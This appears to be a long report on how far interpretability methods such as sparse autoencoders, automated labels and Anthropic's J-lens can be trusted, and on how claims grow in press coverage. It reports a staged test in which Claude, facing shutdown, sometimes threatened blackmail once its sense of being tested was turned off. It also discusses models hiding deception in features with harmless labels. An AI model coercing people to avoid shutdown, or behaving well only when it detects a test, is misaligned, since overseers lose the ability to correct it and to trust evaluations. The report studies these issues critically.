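The result on unaltered models matters more for ordinary demos. A good visualisation of what a "cat" unit responds to should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. In practice, the visualisations and photographs activated largely different units. Visualisations can still give clues about what a unit detects, but they may not show how it processes real images.

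#### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers now rely more on SAE features than on single neurons, but random networks cause problems for SAE features too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE.

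Another test, called fuzzing, scored each label by having a model judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the right ones for that label. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones.

The labels for the random models may have been correct. A random network can contain a feature that responds to the word "Tuesday", because the network receives the same numbers each time the word appears and passes on some of that pattern. When the researchers gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared, as a control, the scores fell to about chance. A high score therefore shows that a label predicts where a feature is active, but not that the model learned the feature in training.

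In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The label scores did not reflect this difference. The gap in scores was clearer in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which the scores did separate trained from random.

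Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features and combined about 20 at a time into activations of 100 numbers. In the more realistic version of the data, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and one of the other designs found only 3 of the 3,200. The choice of design therefore matters a great deal, but the share of variance reproduced does not, on its own, show which design has found the true features.

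The researchers then trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them.

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

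If an SAE restricted to partly random features scores almost as well as a normal one, the scores are weak evidence that the normal one has found the model's own concepts. The comparison does not show that trained features are just noise, because in one of the partly random versions each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which left some room to learn.

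A few very large numbers can also distort the reconstruction score. Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of the variation in a model's activations, and an SAE reproduces that direction perfectly but loses half of everything else. Its total error is only 5%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this distortion can be substantial in the models it affects. In those models, the features whose removal had the largest effect often reproduced the dominant direction, and they changed when the researchers repeated the training. A group that chose features for a demo by the size of their effect could easily pick these. The paper also reports that selecting features in a different way avoids the problem without retraining the SAE.

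### What a feature's label leaves out

A label can be wrong even when the SAE has found a useful feature. Suppose a feature is active on 100,000 tokens in a large collection of text. If its dashboard shows the 20 tokens with the strongest activations, readers see 0.02% of the tokens that activate it.

All 20 come from legal contracts, so the label is "legal contracts". In fact the feature responds to formal statements of duty, which also appear in technical standards, religious texts and school rules. Only 12,000 of the 100,000 activations are in contracts:

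- The label fits 20 out of 20 examples on the dashboard.
- It fits 12,000 out of 100,000 activations, or 12%.
- It fails on the other 88,000.

If the dashboard had shown 20 activations chosen at random, probably only two or three would have come from contracts. The label looked right because the dashboard showed the strongest activations, which are not a typical sample.

Weak activations may also affect the model less, so counting tokens can exaggerate the error. Suppose activations in contracts have a strength of 5 and the others a strength of 1. Contracts then account for 60,000 of the feature's total activation of 148,000, or about 41%, so the label still misses more than half.

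A random sample would catch this mistake but could miss a smaller one. If a label does not fit 10% of activations, there is still about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 random examples will all fit it. Examples of activations also cannot show where the feature is inactive but should be active according to its label. To find those cases, someone has to use the label to predict the feature's activity in new texts.

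#### How reliable the scores for automatic labels are

Researchers often use a second language model to make such predictions and score the label. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the same feature gets a similar score when researchers change a detail of this procedure. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score:

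- *Simulation* measures how well a model can use the label to predict the feature's strength on each token.
- *Detection* measures how well it can pick out the texts in which the feature is active.
- *Fuzzing* measures how well it can judge whether someone has marked the right tokens.
- *Purity* measures whether the feature's strongest activations all fit the labelled concept.

They changed the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the label, or the wording of the label. For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC):

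ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the procedure changes. If the variance between features is 3 and the variance within them is 1, the ICC is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. The researchers count 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.50 as poor. A value below zero means the scores agree less than they would by chance.

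These are the results for Apertus-8B, the larger model:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to the scores, except in fuzzing. But every score had poor reliability when the examples were replaced with another random set from the same collection. Part of the effect of changing the collection may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on novels. But that can hardly explain the low agreement between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text.

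Choices in the procedure together affected the scores more than the SAE's design did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance, while the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%. A paper could therefore report that one SAE design is easier to interpret than another when the difference comes mostly from the examples drawn.

On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections, which hid much of the variation in individual features' scores. On most measures, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another only about as much as chance would predict, which is an average of 0.4 shared features for lists of ten from about 250. A group that fills a demo with its "most interpretable" features might therefore show almost entirely different ones if it drew the examples again.

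van der Ben and colleagues also found that the labels themselves often stayed similar while their scores changed. Comparing the wording of two labels is therefore not a good way to check whether a score is reliable.

The results also affect the random-network experiment, because Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, the least reliable of the four scores. However, they compared results across many features, and these overall results vary less than the scores of single features. They also found a similar pattern with detection. Their conclusion about overall scores is therefore better supported than a claim about a single feature would be.

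This study measured whether scores are consistent, but not whether they are correct. A scoring method that gave a feature the same wrong score every time could still look reliable.

### Three gaps between an explanation and the model

An accurate label for one feature falls far short of explaining the model. Barez and colleagues describe three gaps that can make an explanation look more complete than it is.

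An SAE or a replacement model can reproduce a model's activations without performing the same computation, because different steps can give the same result. For example, (3 + 4)² and 3² + 2 × 3 × 4 + 4² both equal 49, but only the first adds before squaring. The SAE or replacement model may therefore contain features or circuits that do not exist in the original model, or lack ones that do.

**A circuit can be sufficient without being complete.** A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a task in the model. Suppose a model can refuse a dangerous request through either of two circuits, A or B. Researchers who keep only A find that the model still refuses, so A is sufficient. But if they remove A, the model may still refuse by using B. They might wrongly conclude that A plays no part in refusals, or describe A and never find B. Similarly, removing one circuit that produces a harmful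 behaviour could leave a backup in place.

An explanation can remain incomplete after careful work, even for networks far simpler than a commercial language model. According to Barez and colleagues, one group proposed an explanation in 2023 for small networks trained on group operations, a type of mathematical problem. Another group argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account.

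A feature can have a clear, accurate label without affecting the model's answer. In Anthropic's experiment with Spanish passages, for example, the model relied on its "Spanish" pattern in only some of the tasks.

#### A search that covers 30% of the computation

These gaps matter most when researchers report that they did not find something. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a group that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports "we found no deception circuit", even though one could be in the other 70%.

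A simple calculation shows how little such a search might prove. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has a deception circuit. Assume the circuit is equally likely to be in any part of the computation, and that the search always finds it if it is in the part examined. The chance that it exists but the search misses it is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The chance that it does not exist is 0.80. After the search finds nothing, the probability that the circuit exists is:

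0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80) ≈ 15%

The search lowered the estimate only from 20% to about 15%. If it had covered 90% of the computation, the estimate would have fallen to about 2%.

Even this calculation overstates how reliable the search is. Researchers cannot yet measure what percentage of a model's computation they have examined, and they may not recognise a deception circuit when they see one. They also tend to examine the parts their tools can read, which may not be the parts where a problem is most likely. For instance, in the attribution graph for the malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were unreadable.

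Choosing features by their labels causes a similar problem. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contribute to deception and concludes that the model is safer. But the model might deceive people using features with harmless labels, such as politeness or keeping a story consistent, and the team would never have checked those features.

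### What people read into a display

The clearest evidence on how people misread interpretability tools comes from data scientists using older tools for simpler models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a model trained to predict whether people in the United States earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and a tool that showed how the model used each piece of information. The researchers had deliberately added several common faults to the data.

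In one study, researchers changed the recorded age of some high earners to 38, which caused a jump in the model's predictions at that age. Four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Only one noticed that three job categories were different names for the same thing. Ten recognised the broader problem that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today.

The researchers followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Even after a tutorial, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some favoured putting the model into use despite noticing something suspicious about it. This happened even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though less often with experienced participants.

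Some participants trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available. This is a particular concern for groups that release interpretability tools, since people may take the release itself as a sign that a tool works. But the study did not include a comparison group without tools, so it cannot show whether the tools made participants' judgement worse.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that made that comparison with 119 people who had experience of machine learning. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. One group worked without interpretability tools, two groups used fixed charts and two used interactive tools. People with the fixed charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as people without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

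The researchers think the participants stopped when they had an answer that seemed good enough. They give the example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. A viewer has to find a change that would make the model predict that a 37-year-old survivor had died. Raising the age to 70 would not work for this passenger, who was travelling first class, but a viewer might choose it because the charts show that older people were less likely to survive. The charts are accurate about the overall trend, which does not hold in this case.

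Participants who used the interactive tools still settled for inaccurate answers, and they reported more mental effort and found the tools harder to use. This seems to conflict with the study of Transformer Explainer, in which an interactive website taught people more than a blog post or videos did. But an interactive tool might help people learn how a type of model works, as in that study, without helping them judge a particular dataset and model, which was the task here.

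People who answered accurately tended to be less confident, more sceptical and less satisfied with the tool. This suggests that a group should not treat visitors' satisfaction as evidence that they have understood a demo. The finding was exploratory, so it does not show that making a tool less pleasant would make people more careful.

Kaur and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues found that people took the mere existence of an explanation as a sign that a model was accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could more easily predict what a model would do when it used only a few pieces of information. The study also found that people were more likely to follow a model's mistakes when they were shown too much of its workings.

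None of these studies tested feature dashboards, attribution graphs or the J-lens. The tools in the 2020 and 2024 experiments explain predictions made from tables of data, and participants can often check an answer against that data. People using displays of a language model's internals have less to check against, so they may make more mistakes, though the strange words in some displays might make them more cautious.

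### Whether users can catch these errors

However, researchers often found these errors using the same kinds of materials that groups release. Heap and colleagues could test an untrained version of Pythia because its developers had published the model's original random weights. Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia-160M that others had trained and shared. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs with open-source code, each in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Barez and colleagues argue that openness helps people find failures that might otherwise stay hidden.

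Checking a method against a baseline takes fairly little effort. A researcher can run the same method on a randomised version of the model and see whether the result is much weaker. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only some layers or using a partly trained model, since each comparison rules out a different explanation. But the paper treats beating a random network as a low bar. Several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour could all pass that test.

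Interventions such as the spider-to-ant swap can test whether the model uses what a display shows, but a general score for interventions can be less informative. In the experiment with partly random SAEs, an intervention test that tried to change one fact without changing others did not distinguish them from fully trained SAEs.

Researchers also disagree about when an intervention is misleading. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a model's activations along chosen directions can produce the expected answer by activating a route the model does not normally use, which they called an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that this definition would also reject some good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the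 method, but agreed that the examples were useful to the field.

Most of these checks require programming and access to the model's activations. A visitor to a hosted demo can run them only if the website provides the controls, and outsiders cannot run them on closed models. Even people with access may not check. Most of the data scientists in the 2020 study missed the jump in predictions at age 38, although they had the data, the model and the tool.

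## How claims grow between the paper and the public

An interpretability result usually reaches the public in several steps. Researchers run an experiment and describe it in a paper. Their organisation summarises the paper in a post, then shortens the post for a video or social media. Journalists report on the result, and someone may later cite it in a policy argument. Each version tends to be shorter than the last, and writers often save space by cutting the conditions that limit the claim. Readers can end up with a false belief even if nobody wrote anything plainly untrue.

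### From J-space to "mind"

The J-space release of July 2026 is a good example because most of these steps are public. Its central claim depends on distinguishing two kinds of consciousness. *Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, such as feeling pain. A thought is *access-conscious* if its owner can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues make claims only about access consciousness and take no position on how it relates to experience.

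The table follows the claim from the paper to a podcast. The last three rows come from Tahir's *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (2026), Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, and *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness*, a podcast episode by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

| Stage | Wording | Qualification missing from that wording |
|---|---|---|
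| Paper | "an analogous functional distinction has emerged in modern AI models" | Most of the experiments used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Company post | "reminiscent of our own minds" | The J-space has only some of the architecture that workspace theory describes in the brain |
| Post on X | "we found something similar in Claude: the J-space" | The similarity is in function, not experience |
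| News headline | "the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI" | The J-lens captures this activity only approximately |
| News headline | "its own brain space" | The J-space is not a separate part of the model, and uses the same neurons as everything else |
| Podcast title | "Finding a Precondition for Consciousness" | Scientists disagree about whether consciousness requires a workspace |

The paper already uses mental language. It opens by comparing the mind to an ocean, and Gurnee and colleagues describe their measurements as a window into a model's "thought processes". Anthropic goes further in its post for general readers, which refers to Claude's "internal thoughts" and describes a word as "on its mind" when the matching pattern is active.

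The company also states the main limit clearly in two places. In the post's introduction, it writes, "None of this tells us whether Claude is conscious in the way people are". Near the end, it explains that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences, and that perhaps no experiment could. It calls the J-lens "undoubtedly an imperfect method" and lists several differences between Claude and the brain. For example, the brain sustains its workspace with signals that cycle through the same circuits, while Claude's develops over a single pass through the network.

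However, the post makes other strong claims that these disclaimers do not cover. Anthropic writes that it can now make a "meaningful distinction" between decisions Claude made deliberately and those that happened automatically. This is a strong claim for a method that misses every concept without a single-token name.

Some journalists kept the disclaimer but dropped other details. The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden ‘thinking’ workspace* reports that Anthropic says it has not proved that Claude is conscious, and notes that the company's earlier claims met with scepticism. But it also says the J-space "makes Claude smarter". In the experiment behind that claim, removing the J-space reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, while Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before.

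In the newspaper column *Inside AI's mind*, Au asks whether Claude has something like a global workspace and decides that the answer "looks like a yes". He credits the researchers with responsibly saying that they had not shown that Claude has feelings. He also writes that the J-space holds 20 to 30 ideas at once, but that is roughly the number of active words. A later estimate put the number of ideas at about six.

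The interactive viewer can mislead in a different way. Mint opened its report with the counting example, in which words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" also rank high. The prompt had asked for introspection, but a visitor might take these words as a sign of self-awareness. Gurnee and colleagues present the example as one of the model holding concepts, as instructed, while doing something else.

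The harshest criticism of the release's framing came from a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026). Its author accepts that Anthropic separates access from experience, but argues that the title, the theory and the comparisons with people still suggest an inner life. The author sees this as a way to set Claude apart from competing products and encourage users to become attached to it. That is a guess about motives, and the commentary also contains errors. It describes a paper with more than 80 figures as short, and cites a subtitle that the paper does not have.

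#### Two results that lost their conditions

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. Across the 40 concepts they tried, the forbidden one nearly always appeared in the J-lens, often along with "damn" or a word like "failure".

In the finished model, words beginning with "fail" reached the lens's top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" did so in 82%. In the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. These words did not appear in either model when the researchers asked it to think about the concept.

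The researchers "tentatively" interpret this as a trace of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. They call it more speculative than their other findings on self-monitoring, because they have not shown that the failure itself produces the words. The instruction not to think about something might be enough to bring up "damn", whether or not the model succeeds.

Neither Anthropic, in its post, nor Dehaene and Naccache, in their commentary, mentions that the instruction alone might explain the words. Anthropic writes that it is "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". Dehaene and Naccache classify the result as error monitoring and describe the words as appearing "after failing to comply with suppression instructions".

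A second example comes from a staged blackmail test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that the executive planning to shut it down was having an affair. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and the model never threatened blackmail. When the researchers turned off the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by knowing that it was in a test.

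In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda is more cautious about this result. Turning off the pattern for "fake" may change the model's behavior simply by making it less likely to write the word, since what a model has written affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model avoided blackmail even when it had not written that the situation was fake.

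Huxiu reported that Claude "directly" made the threat once the researchers had erased its knowledge of the test, but omitted that Claude did so only some of the time. The author then suggests that safety tests in general may measure a model's skill at taking tests rather than its values. That worry is reasonable, but one staged scenario with a disputed intervention is not enough to establish it.

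#### Four claims in one paper

Nanda divides the paper into four claims and accepts some much more readily than others.

| Claim | What it says | How far Nanda accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | The model has a "cognitive space" that stores some of the intermediate results of a computation | Persuaded, though not of every detail about how the space works |
| Methodological | The logit lens and the J-lens can both find this space, and the J-lens is better | Persuaded |
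| Pragmatic | The J-lens is useful in practice, for example when checking a model for dangerous behaviour | Somewhat persuaded; he expects it to be moderately useful for Google's Gemini |
| Philosophical | The space is analogous to a global workspace | No strong opinion; he does not feel qualified to judge |

The headlines focused on the philosophical claim, which Nanda finds the least interesting. The paper barely changed his views on whether models are conscious or have moral significance.

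Nanda had expected something like the scientific claim. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass, a model would naturally calculate 7 first and then need to keep it somewhere. That should be the residual stream, through which each layer passes on its results. If many later steps can use the same result, storing it in a consistent form makes sense. Nanda calls this a working memory. The term comes from psychology, but it describes most of what the experiments found without raising the question of whether the model has experiences.

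His replication on an open-weight model was only partly successful. It supports the scientific and methodological claims but has no bearing on whether Claude has experiences.

A summary can also strengthen a claim by changing a verb. In *No Space Like J-Space*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the paper section by section and repeatedly writes that the researchers "establish" their findings. He uses the word for the fourth section, on the structure of the J-space, though Nanda singles out that section's details as not fully convincing.

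#### The invited commentaries

Two of the three commentaries that Anthropic invited discuss consciousness in detail, and in both the commentators go further than the company did.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They think being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". If they are right, evidence of access is evidence of consciousness. They expect the supposed further problem of experience to disappear as scientists explain how the brain processes information. They conclude that, for people who define consciousness by function, Claude has many of the ingredients that would suggest some degree of it.

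They also list what is missing. In the human brain, information seems to enter the workspace suddenly and completely once it passes a threshold, and they think the researchers have not yet fully shown this in Claude. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so it probably lacks a continuous sense of self. Dehaene discloses that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary.

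Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three versions of the workspace claim:

- **A privileged set.** Some of the model's internal patterns are available for report and reasoning. They find strong support for this.
- **A privileged stream.** These patterns also form a connected whole, in which earlier contents influence what enters next. They see signs of this but are not convinced.
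- **A workspace as the theory describes it.** The stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them. The paper does not show that Claude has such modules.

Part of their doubt about the stream comes from how the J-lens works. The method looks for patterns that affect what the model might say later, so the patterns it finds should be influential. Their influence alone does not show that they belong to one system.

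Butlin and colleagues still consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that mechanistic interpretability has found in language models. But they recommend only a modest increase in the probability people assign to these models having experiences. Scientists developed workspace theory to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people, who all have living brains and bodies. The theory could therefore leave out something essential that humans share and Claude lacks.

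Another experiment raises the question of whether anything could feel good or bad to Claude. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of an answer in which Claude chose an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-lens, although in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. The researchers describe this as an unvoiced objection. Butlin and colleagues find it striking, but point out that thinking something is bad is different from feeling bad.

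### Sparse autoencoders: the hopes and the reassessment

SAEs have a longer history of large claims. Researchers developed them partly because of *superposition*, the theory that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron activations. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, two neurons represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 represent "dog", and activations of 1 and 0.5 represent "apple".

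Under this scheme, each neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning it takes part in several unrelated concepts. An SAE is supposed to separate the concepts. The blog's author introduced Anthropic's first results in 2023 by joking that the company claimed to have looked inside an AI "and seen its soul", and warned that he might only barely understand the paper.

Hopes were high in 2024, when Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public try Golden Gate Claude. The start-up Goodfire built on the same method, which uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes training an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, labelling the features automatically and using them to change the model's replies.

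Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page introducing an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, refers to "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". That is a much bigger claim than finding useful features, because a sparse autoencoder can produce many readable features and still miss most of a model's concepts, as the tests on artificial data showed.

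In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with SAEs on practical tasks and made SAE research a lower priority. Other groups had similar problems. According to the notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two members of Goodfire, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations sometimes do better than SAE features at tasks such as detecting made-up statements, harmful intent and private information. One likely reason is that SAEs fail to reconstruct part of the activations, and that part may contain information the classifier needs.

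Criticism of SAEs can also go further than the evidence. Claflin writes in *Feature Integration Spaces*, which proposes an alternative, that SAEs "consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity". Results on practical tasks support a narrower conclusion, that a simpler method is often better when someone already knows what they want to detect. An SAE may still be useful to someone who does not know what to look for.

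In July 2026, Nanda called SAEs "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed", and he thought much the same of the J-lens. He expects SAEs to find more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also to produce more noise. In Anthropic's tests with an automated auditor, he judged the J-lens moderately better than SAEs in some settings but not all.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neuronpedia's list of releases includes SAEs for newer open-weight models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and a collection from Alibaba. It also includes AxBench, a project on steering with "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders" in its title.

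### "Neural networks are already clean"

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay questioning the problem that SAEs were meant to solve. He had helped write an influential 2020 paper about a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Many researchers took that neuron as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

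He calls the general pattern *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones during training. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples might think they were unrelated.

thezvi quotes the essay's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. About 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job, often with some related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. Nobody yet understands the other 2–4%. The poles are the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, which Cammarata counts separately.

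#### What the percentages compare

Press reports often set the 90% beside a much lower figure from Cammarata's work at OpenAI in 2023. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, "about 2%" and "near 90%" appear in consecutive sentences. thezvi objects that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a third figure, which is better to compare with the 90% because both come from the same model.

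| Year | Model | What Cammarata counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons | Neurons that he could interpret | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

Even on the same model, the increase from 1.7% to 70% is large. Given the sample size, chance should move the 70% figure by only about four percentage points in either direction. The greater uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning. A strict judge might give the "do it yourself" neuron three meanings, while Cammarata gives it one main meaning with offshoots. The percentage can therefore rise because researchers have better tools or because they use a looser definition.

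According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. A comparison with random directions would help, since random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did in the BERT experiment.

Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how the model behaves. Nanda told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that the danger could be in the combination. The unexplained share also matters, because 3% of the two million poles in a model with one million neurons would be 60,000 poles that nobody understands.

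#### Reactions and checks

Some early reactions were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, suggested that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. thezvi quotes another observer who noticed that most of the excitement came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field thought the essay was "fine". Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

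Ball was more careful in a longer Hyperdimensional piece, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he warned that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about the neurons but wrong about what they imply. The short post, which didn't include that warning, had reached people first.

Cammarata also hedged, calling the essay a working hypothesis, the language-model results preliminary, and his most optimistic conclusion "highly speculative". None of this is in the title. Similarly, Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* has a headline about a scientist who believes he is close to solving the problem, but the article calls his idea a hypothesis. Many more people see a title than read the article, so a careful author can still spread an exaggerated claim by choosing a bold title.

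Nobody seems to have independently checked the 90% estimate yet. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and Goodfire has yet to publish a companion paper with the technical details. Cammarata reports similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3, but outsiders will need the companion paper to assess them.

The closest independent support for Cammarata's view that researchers can study neurons without first untangling them came before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLPs are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features, and used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. But sparse means only that a few neurons account for a given result, and each of those could still have several meanings.

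### Claims to legislators

People arguing about policy often need a simple yes or no, which makes it easy to describe partial progress as a solved problem. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told legislators that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, meaning that people could now understand how AI models reach their outputs. If that had been true, it would have greatly weakened one of the main arguments for regulating these models.

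The research of the time did not support the statement. In the same year, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and Anthropic's first SAE results came from a very small model. In October 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in a talk, quoted by Xataka, that he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might find interesting clues. Two years later, Ball welcomed Cammarata's essay but still described mechanistic interpretability as "very far from being solved".

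IBTimes UK now makes a more careful version of the same argument, suggesting that arguments about public trust, oversight and regulation will weaken if models are easier to read than people thought. However, a regulator would want to know whether a company can predict and control what its model does. Labelling most neurons does not guarantee that, and the article gives no evidence that it does.

Claims about J-space could lead to the opposite demand. If legislators came to believe that Claude has experiences, they might consider rules to protect it. Butlin and colleagues think the results are a reason to take the moral status of language models more seriously, but they remain highly uncertain about whether the models have experiences, and they say people would need to know much more before deciding how to treat such a system. Legislators who knew only the podcast's title would not know about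 these reservations.

### Plain language and false security

It would be hard to explain these results without metaphors. A literal description of the J-space would involve sparse combinations of vectors that, on average, raise the scores of later tokens, and few members of the public would keep reading. Nanda, who is careful about the philosophical claim, still writes about reading an AI's mind when he explains why the work matters.

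Comparisons with people can also help scientists think of experiments. For example, Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a test in which people seem to need conscious access to link two events separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed a version for Claude, using word lists in which the first word determines the last. A list that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report that, in preliminary results, removing the J-space made the last word harder to predict when the gap was long, but not when the two words were next to each other.

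Critics worry that readers will overestimate how reliable the tools are. A company might see no suspicious words in the J-lens and decide that its model is safe. Nanda does not expect the lens to flag everything important, and thinks it may not help at all in some investigations. The risk is greatest when readers act on a claim, so hedges matter more in documents for regulators or safety teams than in light news stories.

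Nobody seems to have shown that overclaiming about interpretability has caused harm. There is no well-documented case of a company weakening its safeguards because it believed an exaggerated claim, or of a law failing because legislators believed one. Nobody seems to have surveyed what people believed about Claude after reading the J-space coverage, either. The experiments in which people misjudged models after seeing explanations make the worry plausible, but those experiments used charts rather than news stories.

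The statement by Andreessen Horowitz is the easiest case to investigate, because legislatures publish reports and transcripts of debates. If a committee repeated the claim, or a legislator gave it as a reason to oppose a rule, that would be evidence that it influenced policy. The statement alone shows only that legislators received it.

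## Misuse of released methods and faster progress in AI capabilities

A released method can do harm even when it works exactly as described. Someone could use it to make a model behave badly, or a developer could use it to build a more powerful model. People in AI safety call the second risk *capability spillover*.

Evidence of spillover into AI capabilities is easier to find than evidence of misuse, but that doesn't make spillover the larger risk. Spillover comes mostly from researchers doing their ordinary work, who often name the papers that gave them an idea. People who misuse a method to make a model do what its developer tried to prevent rarely publish what they have done.

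### Misuse

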